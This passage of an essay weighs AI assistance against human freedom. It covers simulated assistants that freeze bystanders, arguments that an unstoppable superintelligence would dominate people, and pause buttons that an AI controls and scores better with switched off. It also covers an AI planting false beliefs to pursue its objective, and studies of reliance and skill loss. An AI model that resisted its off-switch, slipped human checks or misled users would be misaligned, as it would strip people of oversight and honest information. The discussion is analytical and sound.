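The differences between the two kinds of training could easily be chance in the first two rows, but they are too large for that in the last two. The assistant that inferred goals used its freezing power heavily. Yang and colleagues suggest that it treated the bystander's movements as interference with the user's goal. The assistant that maximised empowerment already expected the bystander to move at random, so it had less reason to stop this. Greater power to interfere therefore did not always mean more harm, and trying to increase the user's options was safer for the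 bystander than trying to infer the user's goal.

Even so, the better assistant disempowered the bystander in more than a quarter of layouts under every condition, sometimes by standing on the square the bystander wanted to reach. In one layout the bystander started boxed into a corner, and the assistant never moved the box because nothing the user wanted ever appeared there. The assistant had taken nothing away from this bystander, but the bystander depended on an assistant that worked for someone else.

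The percentages come from a comparison with a random assistant, which will sometimes free a trapped bystander by accident as it shuffles boxes about. Some of the bystanders counted in the percentages may therefore have been no worse off than with no assistant. The users and bystanders were also programs that never changed their behaviour in response to the assistant, whereas a real person who kept getting frozen would complain or leave.

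An obvious remedy is to reward the assistant for the bystander's empowerment as well as the user's. Yang and colleagues tried this on 110 layouts. The ordinary empowerment assistant had disempowered the bystander in 106 of them. In those layouts, the new assistant raised the bystander's empowerment in 52 per cent and made no significant difference in the rest, but the user reached significantly fewer goals.

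Heitzig and Potham's objective counts everyone from the start and gives the most weight to those with the least power. If the weight for inequality is 1 and two people each start with two certain options, the AI cannot make up for reducing one person to one option by giving the other any amount of power. This protects the bystander in the AI's calculations but gives them no way to object if the AI calculates wrongly.

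### Would a friendly AI still be a master?

Heitzig and Potham accept that an AI of this kind might gain more power for itself than it gives to people. For example, it might do research and report findings that only it understood well enough to use. They consider it debatable whether this would be a problem if people were gaining power too.

In *Friendly AI will still be our master*, the philosopher Robert Sparrow (2023) starts from a 1970 remark by Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, that if we are lucky, computers might decide to keep us as pets. Many people who worry about AI far more intelligent than humans try to ensure that it will be friendly. Sparrow argues that friendliness would not be enough. If such an AI could interfere in people's choices whenever it liked, and only its good will held it back, those people would be in the position of a slave with a kindly master.

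Although governments can interfere in people's choices too, Pettit does not think that every government dominates its citizens. Sparrow's explanation is that power is compatible with freedom only when it is "hostage to reason". A government has to justify what it does in terms its citizens accept, and if it cannot convince them, they can check it and ultimately overthrow it. A friendly AI might meet the first requirement by consulting people and explaining all its decisions. But the literature on superintelligence assumes that such an AI could outwit any attempt to limit it, so people could not check or overthrow it if its explanations failed to convince them.

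Suppose the designers of a superintelligence could guarantee that it would never want to harm anyone. Sparrow replies that it could still harm people if it wanted to, and that they would be free only if its design made it impossible for it ever to want to. But Sparrow doubts that anyone could impose such a limit on a superintelligence, and adds that locking in an AI's motives would also lock in its idea of people's interests, which might come to differ from their own. Sparrow concludes that anyone who considers superintelligence a real prospect should reconsider whether to research AI at all.

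It is hard to see why people's freedom should depend on whether an AI is unable to want to harm them or is only guaranteed never to want to. Carter and Shnayderman had human masters in mind when they dismissed the perfectly reliable master as unrealistic. An AI whose designers had reliably fixed its motives would be much closer to perfectly reliable, and on their view it would leave people nearly as free as before. Whether anyone should build a superintelligent AI could therefore depend on who is right in their dispute with Pettit, even though the dispute mattered little in practice to a landowner's tenants. For now, designers cannot guarantee an AI's motives, so people who care only about probabilities have plenty of reason to share Sparrow's caution.

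Luck (2024), in *Freedom, AI and God*, accepts that a friendly superintelligence would dominate people but denies that this has to be bad. Luck points out that the argument against such domination would also show that we ought to want God not to exist, since we could not overthrow God either. Luck then imagines a future in which humanity has grown decadent and fearful and decides to destroy every alien civilisation that might threaten it. An AI that could never act against humanity's interests would let this happen. Luck thinks we should prefer an AI that could act against those interests and would step in, and concludes that we should want as much freedom as is compatible with someone being able to stop us for the right reasons.

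The alien example is a good argument for having someone who can prevent atrocities, but a weaker one for having someone nobody can check, because police forces prevent crimes and still answer to courts. The comparison with God also leaves out a point that matters to Sparrow, that nobody is deciding whether to build God. Luck also appeals to the philosopher Anca Gheaus's argument that parents have to dominate their children to some extent, because removing that power would deprive children of intimacy and adequate care. But children usually grow up and leave, whereas Sparrow's pets never would. Luck does not claim that adults resemble children in this respect, and is not particularly confident that a superintelligent AI would be the right kind of agent to have such power.

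### Human control as a reply

A more direct reply to Sparrow is that an AI does not dominate people who can control it. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026) gives an account of when this works, based on existing institutions that make important decisions without a popular vote. To the extent that these institutions avoid dominating people, they do so because the people they serve can still monitor them and can contest and overrule their decisions. An AI that people can understand and switch off could be acceptable for the same reason, even if it handled much of their business.

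The reply fails if the AI is so much more capable than its overseers that they can no longer overrule it in practice. When an ordinary institution dominates people, they can rewrite its mandate or replace its officials. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* argues that this remedy does not work when the domination comes from the gap in capability itself. A formal right to overrule the AI would then give people about as much control as the New Haven council had over a budget that its members did not understand. So human control is a good answer for an AI that people can still check, but in Sparrow's case it assumes an ability to check the AI that a superintelligence would take away.

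Heitzig and Potham's pause button shows that control can also fail without a large gap in intelligence. It is enough for the AI to control the switch and score better when the switch is off. A defender of human control should therefore want a switch that works however much the AI estimates people need it.

*The Veto Variable* (2026) discusses a stronger form of control, a veto that a human can use at any time and for any reason, and finds a case for it in Pettit's idea of freedom. It notes that such a veto is itself arbitrary power over the AI, which would be a problem if domination can wrong an AI, a question the paper leaves open. A more immediate problem is that most of the people affected would not hold the veto. If a company's executives hold it, they have unchecked discretion over everything the AI does for everyone else.

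### The AI's discretion and its owner's

An AI that obeys its owner perfectly has no discretion of its own, but its users may still be at the owner's mercy, because the more reliably the AI carries out instructions, the more completely the owner controls what it does for them. An AI that nobody could switch off would free its users from the owner's discretion but subject them to the AI's, which is Sparrow's problem. Measures that reduce one kind of discretion can therefore increase the other.

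Sparrow suspected that writers on friendly AI neglect domination partly because many get their funding from organisations that already have vast power over the people who use their products. *The AI stack's architecture is a constitution. It's being written without us* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2026) describes this power over users of the leading AI systems. The same company trains the model, owns the computers it runs on, and can change the terms of access on its own. Users who switch to a rival provider cannot take with them the history that makes an assistant useful. Like Marta, they can leave only by starting again elsewhere. Companies also withdraw models that people have come to rely on.

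The owner can also use the AI to influence people without withdrawing anything. London and Heidari (2023), in *Beneficent Intelligence*, describe a relationship of domination in which one party controls enough of another's information or circumstances to get the choice it wants, whatever the other person values. They argue that dependence on AI systems exposes people to this. An AI might also mislead people in pursuing its own objective. Heitzig and Potham expect that their AI might give people false beliefs about how others will behave, if true beliefs would leave those people less able to reach their goals. They suggest penalising this in the AI's score.

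Two philosophers have debated how far an AI adviser's design can prevent its owner from influencing the user. Benjamin Lang proposed an adviser that helps a person think through what she values. Queloz (2025), in *Dropping Anchor in Rough Seas*, objected that personalised advice could stabilise domination by presenting injustice as a matter for self-improvement. He argued that preventing domination should come first and that the public should be able to contest the adviser's rules. Lang (2025), in *Assessing the Risk of Domination and Depoliticized Aspiration with Personalized AI Advisors*, replied that once the adviser has a user, it should take in information only from her. A company could then influence her only through the assumptions it had built in, such as those about logic, evidence and how people's values change. Lang grants that getting companies or governments to follow this design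 is a separate problem, and that their compliance would be hard to verify.

This would protect against steering, but it would not stop the owner from switching the adviser off or raising the price. A user who had confided in the adviser for years would feel the loss more than most.

Queloz also describes a power the adviser would have even with no company behind it. In a dispute about what the user really values, it could tell her that she had felt differently on 132 earlier occasions. Lang answers that strong evidence should be hard to resist, and that the user would be right to give way if 30 friends and relatives told her the same thing. But the friends could disagree with one another, and she could ask each of them separately, whereas she has only one adviser, and it chose which 132 occasions to mention. She would be safer if she could search the record herself or show it to someone else.

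*Digital Domination* (2025) argues that both algorithms and the companies that develop them should be accountable to the people they affect. Even Heitzig and Potham's hedge against dependence would need this accountability, because somebody has to choose the chance of failure that the AI assumes. In Ama's case, an AI that assumed a chance below about 6 per cent would take over her work and let her skills lapse. A company that earns more when its customers cannot manage without it would have a reason to choose a low number, and Ama would probably never learn what it was.

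## What happens to people who rely on AI assistants, and when the help is removed

We have to study people to find out whether Ama would really lose her skills, because we can't derive the answer from a formula in an AI's objective. Some researchers have searched records of conversations with AI assistants for users who delegate too much to them. Others have given people an AI for a while and then tested them without it.

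### What 1.5 million conversations contain

In January 2026, researchers at Anthropic, the University of Toronto and the ACS Research Group published the first large study of such records, *Who's in Charge?* They call a person *situationally disempowered* to the extent that her beliefs about reality are inaccurate, her value judgements are not authentically her own, or her actions do not fit her values. Suppose a woman wants to comment on a plan to clear a local forest. An AI might convince her that the forest is scrubland, or pressure her into ranking jobs above wildlife when that isn't her own view. It might also write a comment that misstates her view, which she submits because she is too busy to check it.

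In the last case, she could have written the comment herself. The definition concerns what happens to someone in a situation, regardless of what she is able to do, so it measures neither conferred nor independent power. It comes closer to measuring what Freire called prescription.

The researchers could seldom tell what a user's values were from a transcript, so they rated each conversation's *potential* to disempower the user. Their sample was 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. A small Claude model filtered out those where disempowerment was hardly relevant, such as purely technical ones, and a larger one rated the rest from "none" to "severe". For value judgements, the rating was mild if the user occasionally asked for the AI's opinion and severe if the user trusted nobody else's ethical guidance.

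Severe cases were rare. According to Anthropic's summary, about 1 conversation in 1,300 had severe potential to distort beliefs, 1 in 2,100 to distort value judgements and 1 in 6,000 to distort actions. If an assistant handled 100 million conversations a day, about 76,000 of them would have severe potential to distort beliefs. Mild cases were more common, at between 1 in 50 and 1 in 70 for each kind. About 8 per cent of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for some kind of distortion, compared with less than 1 per cent of those on software.

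These figures are imprecise. The larger model's ratings fell within one level of a human's more than 95 per cent of the time, but on a four-level scale that is a loose test of agreement. If the model wrongly flagged one ordinary conversation in 2,000 as severely distorting someone's beliefs, such mistakes would make up about two-thirds of the conversations it flagged as severe. The study may also have missed harm, since people who act on bad advice don't always tell the AI what happened.

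Users usually asked for the answers they got, with questions like "what should I do" or "am I wrong", and accepted them with little argument, much like the peasants who apologised to Freire's educator for talking. *Who's in Charge?* acknowledges that deference isn't always a bad sign, since patients defer to doctors. But about 1 conversation in 2,500 showed severe dependence, with users saying they could not get through the day without the AI. Roughly a quarter of the conversations with moderate or severe dependence came from people whose other sources of support had collapsed, leaving them, like Marta, without a realistic alternative.

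The researchers also examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. The share with moderate or severe potential rose, especially from about June 2025. It also rose within the riskiest topics, so a shift towards personal subjects cannot explain all of the increase. But the group of people giving ratings may have changed over that period. Also, as models make fewer simple mistakes, users complain about fewer of them, so other conversations make up a larger share of the sample.

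Users gave these conversations a thumbs-up more often than average. Ratings fell below average when users seemed to have acted on the AI's advice and regretted it, but stayed high when users had apparently adopted false beliefs. This is unsurprising, because people who still hold a false belief have no reason to resent its source.

A company that trained a model on such ratings might therefore teach it to disempower people. The researchers tested one of Anthropic's preference models, which score possible answers during training, on 360 prompts designed to elicit disempowering replies. Choosing the answers it scored highest did not much change how common such replies were. That is better than the user ratings alone would suggest, but a company that wanted to protect its users' judgement would need a preference model that gave higher scores to answers that did so.

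### What the logs leave out

Suppose Ama asks an AI to balance her books every month for a year. The log of her requests would not show whether she could still balance them herself. If she then stops asking, she may have learned to do it, hired a clerk or moved to another company's assistant, and the log would not show which. *Who's in Charge?* examined each conversation separately, so it could not have shown even that she asked every month and then stopped.

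Fan (2026), in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, argues that most evidence on AI and skill has this gap. Companies hold millions of conversations but do not test users afterwards without AI. Experimenters do run such tests, but on at most about a thousand people, usually students or novices. Fan concludes that nobody can yet say whether AI is eroding skills across a whole population.

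### Testing people without the AI

In the best-known experiment, nearly 1,000 Turkish high-school students practised mathematics. According to Knowledge at Wharton, one group had a chatbot much like ChatGPT, another had a version that used teachers' input and gave hints instead of answers, and the rest had only their usual materials. Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024) report in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* that students used the plain chatbot as a "crutch". During practice, they did 48 per cent better than the students without AI, but they did 17 per cent worse in the exam that followed, when nobody had AI.

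Fan reports that the students who got hints did 127 per cent better in practice and showed no detectable deficit in the exam. Their lead had also disappeared by then, so the hints seem to have prevented the harm without teaching them much more than a textbook would have. We can't tell how much of the benefit came from the hints and how much from the teachers' input.

The students with the plain chatbot may have learned less than the others over the same period, rather than become worse at mathematics. This still supports the dependence claim, because they ended up less able to do mathematics on their own than they would have been without help. But in that case the remedy is to give them the practice they missed, since they have no lost skill to recover.

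Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, found much the same among 52 programmers, most with years of experience, who had to learn an unfamiliar code library. Half had an AI assistant that could write the whole solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI. Anthropic reports that those who had used the assistant averaged 50 per cent and the rest averaged 67 per cent. The AI did not make people significantly faster on average, partly because some spent up to 11 minutes composing questions.

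The gap was widest on questions about finding errors in code. Programmers without AI had run into more errors and had to fix them, which gave them practice that the others missed. Losing this skill is a problem because people need it to notice when an AI has written something wrong.

Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted the AI users into six groups by how they used it. The groups that had the AI write everything, drifted into doing so, or kept asking it to fix their errors averaged between 24 and 39 per cent on the quiz. Those that asked only about concepts, or asked for explanations along with code, averaged 65 and 68 per cent, about the same as people without AI. Two people who had the AI write the code and then questioned it until they understood averaged 86 per cent. No group had more than seven members, and participants chose their own methods, so the better learners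 may have been the ones who asked better questions.

In an unplanned finding from the pilot studies, between a quarter and a third of participants from one recruitment site used AI after being told to work without it. They may only have wanted to finish quickly, rather than depended on AI, but telling them not to use it was evidently not enough to make them practise.

### Losing the will to try

People can also stop trying, which is the motivational part of the dependence claim. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, ran three randomised trials with 1,222 people. Some participants worked on fractions or reading questions with GPT-5 in a sidebar, where it had already been given the answers. After about ten minutes, the researchers removed it without warning, and everyone faced three more problems alone, any of which they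 could skip without penalty.

| Final problems, without AI | Solved, after using AI | Solved, never had AI | Skipped, after using AI | Skipped, never had AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first trial | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, second trial | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The first trial exaggerates the effect. Liu and colleagues excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the practice problems, but weak participants with an AI could meet that cutoff by copying its answers. The second trial fixed this with a test beforehand, and the gap shrank to six points. In that trial, the difference in skipping was small enough to be due to chance.

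People do not forget how to add fractions in fifteen minutes. Skipping accounts for at most about half of the missing answers, and the control group had also just had more practice. Liu and colleagues suggest that quick answers make unaided work feel slower and harder than before, and that people who never struggle do not find out what they can do. Participants may also have been annoyed at losing the sidebar and seen no reason to try hard at problems that did not affect their pay. The residents in Schulz's experiment also did badly after losing something they had come to expect, and it was hard to separate disappointment from lost ability there too.

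In the second trial, 61 per cent of those with an AI said they had used it mainly to get answers. They solved 65 per cent of the final problems, while people who had asked for hints or clarification solved 76 per cent, almost exactly the control group's rate. People who had ignored the AI solved 89 per cent. An AI they ignored cannot have made them better than the control group, so they were probably already better at fractions. Ability may also explain part of the difference between the other two groups, which weakens the evidence that asking for hints is better than asking for answers.

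All of these tests came immediately after the AI was removed. But Fan reports that in a trial by André Barcaui, 120 students took a surprise test 45 days after studying. Those who had used a chatbot freely scored eleven percentage points lower than those who had studied in the traditional way. So the loss can last for weeks, at least when students never learned the material properly.

### Cases with no loss, or a gain

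Contractor and Reyes (2026) found the opposite effect in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*. They gave 211 undergraduates up to 35 minutes to read about a technical subject, such as gene editing, and write an essay on it. Half could use AI. Immediately afterwards, all the students took a test without it. Those who had been allowed to use AI scored 6.7 percentage points higher than the others, who averaged 56.3 per cent. A week later they were still 5.1 points ahead.

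They had spent about as long on the task, but less of that time writing and more of it reading and searching. They also enjoyed it more. Some broke the rules on the first test, though Contractor and Reyes estimate that this explains only a modest part of the gain. Students with better grades tended to gain more, so the tool could widen the gap between strong and weak students.

The difference from the Turkish result is probably due in large part to the task. People learn algebra by working through the steps, so an AI that does the steps for them takes away the practice. Learning about gene editing depends more on understanding explanations, and an AI can give as many of those as the reader wants. Students who used the AI mainly for explanations kept their gains. Those who had it draft their essays produced better essays at the time, but the improvement disappeared when they had to write alone.

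An AI can also give feedback while leaving the whole exercise to the learner. In a trial with 968 people that Fan describes, participants practised responding to others with empathy while the AI assessed their attempts and advised them. They improved by 0.98 standard deviations, enough to move an average person to about the 84th percentile. It would be hard to practise that skill by reading someone else's replies.

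But making people do more for themselves does not always work better. In a semester-long trial with 329 students, those whose AI told them what to change had nearly three times the odds of revising their work as those whose AI only asked them to reflect. Many novices did not know what to do with a reflective question. Nelson had the same difficulty with Socratic teaching, which he thought worked only with students who were already disciplined.

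Other experiments found no change either way. Fan mentions one with 117 participants, in which those who had ChatGPT's help wrote better essays than the others but did not learn detectably more or less. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) cites another, by Karny and colleagues, in which the AI helped people while they had it but had no measurable effect after it was removed.

AI help therefore tends to weaken people when the AI does the part of the task that would have taught them something, but getting help does not in itself weaken them. This is close to the sensible version of Mill's test, which is whether help displaces an ability the person will need. The evidence for this is still uneven, because researchers have seldom randomly assigned people to get hints or answers, and most comparisons rely on what users chose to do.

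### Months and years of use

Most of these experiments lasted minutes or hours. For longer periods, researchers have had to rely on people who took up AI in their ordinary work or study, which makes it harder to establish cause.

Doctors are the most worrying case, because they already had the skill. In 2025, Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues published a study of several colonoscopy centres in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* reports that doctors found adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer, in 28.4 per cent of unaided examinations before the centres introduced AI and in 22.4 per cent of unaided examinations afterwards.

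A drop of a fifth would matter a great deal to patients. But the study compared two periods and did not assign doctors at random, so the patients or the workload may also have changed. It also doesn't show whether the doctors' performance would recover after a few weeks without the AI. In contrast, Contractor and Reyes cite research by Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues in which an AI seems to have helped customer-support agents learn.

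David Strömberg, Victor Lei and Yanhui Wu followed 26,811 Chinese secondary students for 30 months, according to an account of their working paper on PPC Land, a trade news site. Among students who used AI, homework scores rose by 18 per cent and time spent on homework fell by about a third, but scores in closed-book exams fell by 20 per cent. Students chose when to start using AI, and some may have started because they were already losing interest in the subject.

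*Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) avoids part of this difficulty by using records from a commercial mathematics platform. It compares problems that a chatbot can easily solve with problems it can't, over the eleven quarters after ChatGPT appeared. According to Fan's summary, students spent less time on the easily solved problems, and later did worse on them in supervised tests but better in unsupervised ones. A general decline in effort would not raise unsupervised scores, so many of those students were probably still using AI for the unsupervised tests.

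The damage may also depend on whether people still have to work without AI. Yao (2026), in *When the Scaffold Stays On*, followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a competitive programming website, from 2018 to 2025. Those whose practice showed more signs of reliance on AI improved more slowly, except for people on the rosters of two elite contests. Programmers who must qualify for a contest that bans AI have a strong reason to keep practising without it. Yao favours another explanation, that the contests may select people who use AI well.

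In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people solved logic puzzles with an AI available, then without it. When working alone, those who had chosen to use the AI got 3.42 right per minute, compared with 3.86 for those who had not. People who found the puzzles hard may have asked for more help, so the AI may not have caused the gap. But the users' speed with the AI overstated how well they would do without it, so an employer who sees only finished work could easily overestimate what they can do alone.

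### The withdrawal of June 2026

The United States government in effect did to users of two of Anthropic's models what the researcher did in these experiments, which was to take the AI away. In June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to all its users. It gave Claude Mythos 5 only to partners in a programme called Glasswing (The Tech Outlook, *Anthropic suspends access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, 2026). Days later, on 12 June, the Commerce Department used export controls to forbid the company to provide either model to any foreign national. According to Fortune (2026), this covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic employees.

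The order did not mention American users, but Anthropic said it could comply only by disabling both models for everyone. The government lifted the controls on 30 June. Xinhua's *Anthropic says U.S. government lifts export controls on its powerful AI models* (2026) reports that the company planned to begin restoring access the next day.

Most users lost fairly little. Fable 5 was a few days old, so hardly anyone could have let a skill lapse because of it, and Fortune reports that Claude Opus 4.8 and Anthropic's other, less powerful models remained available. Anyone who had just rebuilt a project around Fable 5 had to use a weaker model for nearly three weeks or switch to a competitor. The Glasswing partners may have had more trouble finding a replacement, since Anthropic had never offered Mythos 5 to the public. The episode is clear evidence for the revocability claim but provides almost no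 evidence about dependence. The test would have been harsher if the government had withdrawn a model that people had used every day for five years, along with every comparable model.

The state gave an order, the company chose how to obey it, and American users lost access because of a rule about other people. The decision did not come from either model, so even a perfectly loyal AI would not have protected these users. A user's real chance of losing help therefore depends on politics and business as well as on the AI, which complicates Heitzig and Potham's proposal to build an assumed chance of failure into an AI's objective.

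Having several providers would have helped here, because the order named one company's models. It would help much less against an order covering every powerful model in the country, since all the providers would become unavailable at once. A less capable model running on the user's own computer would be harder to switch off.

### Calculators, satellites and treasurers

People already depend on many tools, and few feel disempowered by them. *Who's in Charge?* gives the example of someone who forgets how to navigate by the stars but gains GPS. By the paper's definition, she is no less empowered. Losing a skill disempowers her only if she needed it to see the world accurately, judge by her own values or act on them.

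The navigator has still lost some independent power, because she could no longer steer by the stars if the satellites failed. But she has gained far more conferred power, and most sailors would reasonably accept that exchange. The example shows that losing a skill is not always a harm. Similarly, a doctor who finds fewer growths alone but many more with an AI might be better for patients overall, provided the AI is nearly always available.

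When people rely on a tool, what they can fall back on matters more than who owns it. An AI assistant belongs to a company, while a calculator belongs to its user and goes on working whatever its manufacturer thinks of them. But some ordinary tools are also controlled by someone other than the user. The American government runs GPS and could restrict it, though sailors would still have other countries' satellites and any paper charts they carry.

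An AI assistant can leave people with less to fall back on because it does so many things. When a calculator breaks, its owner can still write a letter or ask to borrow a neighbour's calculator. Someone who uses a single assistant for her accounts, letters and decisions loses help with all of them at once if it becomes unavailable. She may also have been relying on it to tell her what to do when something goes wrong.

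People who rely on a tool may lose the skill they need to check it. Losing the ability to do long division rarely matters to someone with a calculator, because calculators almost never get a sum wrong. A navigator can compare her position on the screen with the coast in front of her. But a programmer who cannot find errors has no similar way to check code that an AI wrote for her. This worry shrinks as AI becomes more reliable, but it will remain for questions about what a person wants, because being reliable on other questions doesn't make an AI the authority on that.

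Children are a special case because they need basic skills to learn more advanced ones. Liu and colleagues point out that a pupil who never masters fractions cannot go on to algebra, even though fractions seem like something a calculator could handle. A fifty-year-old accountant who stops doing arithmetic by hand has already used it to learn more advanced skills. Schools therefore have good reason to restrict help that would be harmless in an office, as they do when they teach arithmetic before allowing calculators.

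AI assistants also differ from ordinary tools because they can give opinions about their users' lives. A driver using GPS has already decided where to go, but some users in *Who's in Charge?* asked an AI whether to leave their partners. Ama gives up about as much by letting an AI add up her columns as she would by using a calculator. But if she also lets it decide which contractors the village should trust, she may gradually stop forming her own view, and then she will have no way of telling when it has chosen badly.
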